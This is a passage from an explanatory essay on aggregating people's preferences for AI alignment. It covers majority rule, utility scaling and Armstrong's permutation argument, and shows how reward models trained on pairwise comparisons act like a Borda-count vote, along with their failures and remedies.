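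The theorem also doesn't cover people who violate the axioms, as many people do when given Allais's choices. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, proved similar theorems that require none of the expected utility axioms. But these theorems start from a ranking that already compares one person's welfare with another's, and a group that disagrees may not have such a ranking.

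### Treating people and options alike

Two fairness conditions narrow the choice of method. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if people exchange votes. Neutrality means that if everyone reverses their vote between two options, the result reverses too, so the rules favour neither option. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that for two options, only majority rule satisfies both conditions, gives a result for every combination of votes and responds positively to them. Responding positively means that an extra vote for an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour.

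These conditions differ from the symmetry of a scoring rule, although both involve relabelling. A neutral voting method depends entirely on what people want, while a symmetric scoring rule contains no information about which outcomes anyone wants. A council can have either without the other. If it requires a two-thirds majority to start a war, its voting method isn't neutral, but it can still reward predictors with the symmetric Brier score. A council that decides by simple majority has a neutral voting method, but its scoring rule is asymmetric if it pays predictors a bonus when no plague occurs.

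Neutrality can be too strong. One version requires a group to treat any two pairs of options alike if people's preferences over them have the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking money from Peter, who is rich, to give to Paul, who is poor. Paul favours this and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would have the same pattern if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so a group that approved the first transfer would also have to approve taking money from a poor Peter to give to a rich Paul.

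Majority rule also ignores how much is at stake for the losers. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical powerful AI that acts for billions of people, 51% of whom agree about everything and would mildly like the other 49% to be hurt as much as possible. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other by majority vote would hurt the 49%, however little the majority cares. Human majorities seldom have this opportunity, because oppressing half a country is costly and risky.

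The post also considers a version in which people's delegates negotiate, knowing that a random draw will settle the matter if they fail to agree. A majority with a mild preference would then back down to avoid the risk of losing the draw. But this gives an advantage to anyone who wants to harm everyone else, because the others will concede a great deal to keep that person's wish out of the draw, and will concede more if the threatened harm is greater.

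### Ann, Ben and arbitrary units

A sum takes the strength of people's preferences into account, but only if their utilities share a unit. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between two options:

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Sum with Ben's scale doubled | Product with Ben's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Suppose a group ranks its options by adding up its members' utility numbers, and the sum favours X over Y. Doubling the numbers of one member, Ben, doesn't change any of his choices between lotteries, but it can make the sum favour Y. This reversal violates informational invariance, the principle that a group should rank its options the same way under any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, explains the principle by analogy with measuring the same mass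 in kilograms or grams.

The product is higher for Y both times, because doubling Ben's scale doubles both products. Multiplying utilities therefore doesn't require a common unit, as adding them does, but it does require an agreed zero point for each person. If we add 2 to both of Ben's original utilities, the products become 12 for X and 9 for Y, so X now has the higher product. The same change adds 2 to both sums, so the difference between them stays at 0.5.

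One natural choice of zero is what each person would have if the group did nothing. The product then works only for options that leave everyone above zero, because an option that left both Ann and Ben at −3 would have a product of 9 and could beat options that help them both. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI might do makes someone worse off. If that is right, the product can't be used to choose among the AI's options.

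People sometimes multiply utilities instead of adding them because multiplying favours equality. If one option gives Ann and Ben 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the sums are equal, but the product is 4 for the equal split and 3 for the other. Favouring equality in this way conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Ben a utility of 1 and the other 0, while a safe option gives each of them 0.4. Both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. But the product is 0 however the coin lands and 0.16 for the safe option, so a group that maximises the expected product rejects what both members want. If the group multiplies expected utilities instead, it gets 0.25 for the toss and agrees with its members. But it then prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates Independence.

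Knowing how strongly people prefer one outcome to another helps avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if it allows some comparison between people. Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility returns if each person's utilities have their own unit and zero, with no way to relate one person's scale to another's. If people's utilities share a unit or a zero, some methods satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

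Nebel objects that informational invariance can also hide real changes. If Ben's numbers double, he may have switched to a smaller unit, or he may now have twice as much at stake. In the second case, it seems right for the group to switch to Y. The numbers are the same in both cases, so Nebel replaces them with the amounts of well-being they represent. This clarifies what a sum should add, but somebody still has to find out how much each option matters to Ben.

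### Giving everyone the same variance

One proposal for avoiding that question is to rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance across all the options. This removes the arbitrary units and zero points, and it seems to give everyone an equal say.

Suppose there are 10,000 options. Bob gives one of them a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of Bob's utilities is

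√(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01

so rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies them by about 100. Other people like half the options and dislike the other half. Their utilities of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so rescaling only doubles them. Getting the favourite option is now worth 100 points to Bob, while each of the others loses 2 points if they dislike it. Bob outweighs about 50 of them.

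Bob's influence grows with the square root of the number of options. With the city's 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million options and Bob outweighs 512 people. With 68 features, Bob outweighs more than eight billion people. The same post reaches this conclusion for an AI that acts for all of humanity. It adds that Bob could ask for a new AI that obeys only him, and could treat every other result as worthless.

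The method also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the designer added 10,000 minor variations of Bob's favourite that Bob liked equally well, he would like about half of all the options and have no more influence than anyone else. Anyone who understood the method could also gain influence by pretending to care about only one option.

Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best would keep anyone from having more than one person's influence. But it treats a person who is happy with cheap food and a person who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is fair.

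### When the numbers match

Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, identified a case where the right scale for adding two utility functions seems clear. The case involves one person who is unsure which of two theories of value is correct, rather than two people who disagree. If the theories are equally likely and swapping the options in pairs turns each theory into the other, only labels distinguish them, so the person should add the two utility functions without rescaling either.

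Armstrong extended this to any two theories that use the same set of numbers in a different order. Dora's and Eli's values are an example, since both use 3, 2 and 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 49% chance that Dora's values are correct and a 51% chance that Eli's are. We can describe this as a single utility function that gives 3, 2 and 1 to three unlabelled slots, together with uncertainty about which project belongs in which slot. Ordinary expected utility then applies:

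- clinic: 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 1 = 1.98
- library: 0.49 × 2 + 0.51 × 3 = 2.51
- park: 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51

The library is best. A commenter suspected that this result depended on how one matched slots to projects, but Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. Equal-variance scaling and 0-to-1 scaling also give the same recommendation here, because each method scales identical sets of numbers in the same way.

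Applying the argument to people also requires assuming that people whose numbers match have equally much at stake. Dora might care deeply about all three projects while Eli hardly cares about any. The argument also doesn't apply to Bob and the people who split the options in half, since their numbers don't match. Armstrong presents the argument as suggestive evidence for scaling each utility function separately.

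### Training on comparisons is a vote

Many AI developers already combine people's values without choosing a voting method. They show people pairs of answers from a language model, record which ones they prefer, and fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z from the scores r:

1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

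Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula treats disagreement as random error around a shared standard. When people's preferences really do differ, fitting the formula combines them, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of recent research.

With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is its win rate, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate equal to its real one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

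If the 23 voters were comparing three answers and every pair came up equally often, the average win rates would be 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A. The reward model would rank C first, although most of the voters prefer B to C. The same thing happens in Xing's example of easily noticed differences.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This is often sensible for a chatbot, but it can produce bland answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same tendency. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that the link to the Borda count no longer holds if developers oversample some kinds of answers or if different groups of people judge different pairs.

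Some developers first replace each set of judgments with the majority's choice. This leads to another voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. For the 23 voters, it produces a three-way tie. This data-cleaning decision changes how the system resolves disagreement, probably without anyone discussing it as a question of values.

### Failures and remedies

Halpern and colleagues report several ways this hidden vote goes wrong. One comes from near-duplicates, which language models produce constantly. Suppose the model writes a second version of B in different words, and people have no preference between the two versions. Each version of B now has an average win rate of 51.4%, compared with 50.7% for C, so B moves into first place even though nobody's opinion has changed.

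One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so the two versions of B would count for roughly as much as one. Researchers have proved that a weighted form of the training objective is robust to near-duplicates in this sense. However, the designer has to decide how to measure closeness, and two medical answers that differ by a single word may give opposite advice.

Reward models can contradict a unanimous preference. This can't happen if each answer has a separate score, but a real reward model has to score answers it has never been given before, so it relies on features that answers share. Suppose the only feature were length. If people usually prefer shorter answers, the model learns to penalise length. It then ranks a longer answer below a shorter one even when everybody prefers the longer one because it contains a vital warning. Real reward models use far richer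 features, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that the failure can occur for a broad family of training objectives, and for richer models as well as simple weighted sums.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. If 60% of people prefer one answer by 1 point and 40% prefer another by 10 points, the second answer has a much higher total value, but the data show only a 60–40 split in favour of the first. In the model that Halpern and colleagues discuss, people value answers between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, the average value of the Borda winner can be lower than that of the best answer by a factor of about η or more. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a factor better than about η/2.

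A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. Asking each person for a second comparison can help, because only people with strong views give answers that show a pattern across the two. Under some assumptions about how values relate to features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold which values. The designer still has to choose whether to maximise a sum, a product or some other measure.

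Another remedy keeps the comparisons but doesn't reduce them to a single score for each answer. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers such that, on average, no other answer or mixture of answers wins a majority contest against it. For the 23 voters, it chooses B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C, the Borda winner, with 1/11. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself. This method achieves the factor of about η/2, the best possible guarantee with one comparison per person.

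A lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same question many times better than it suits a council with one project to build. It also doesn't protect minorities from a majority. If one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the 51% in the earlier example would still get their way. Adding near-copies of an answer can also affect the lottery, though adding exact copies doesn't.

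Developers can also train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar views. The system can then show a range of answers, look for a statement that most groups accept, or let users pick the model that suits them. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching answers closely to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

A separate model for each person isn't enough when a decision affects everyone. A chatbot can give Dora, Eli and Fay three different answers, but their council can build only one project. They need to agree on a voting method before they see the forecasts, because afterwards each of them could argue for whichever method makes their favourite win.
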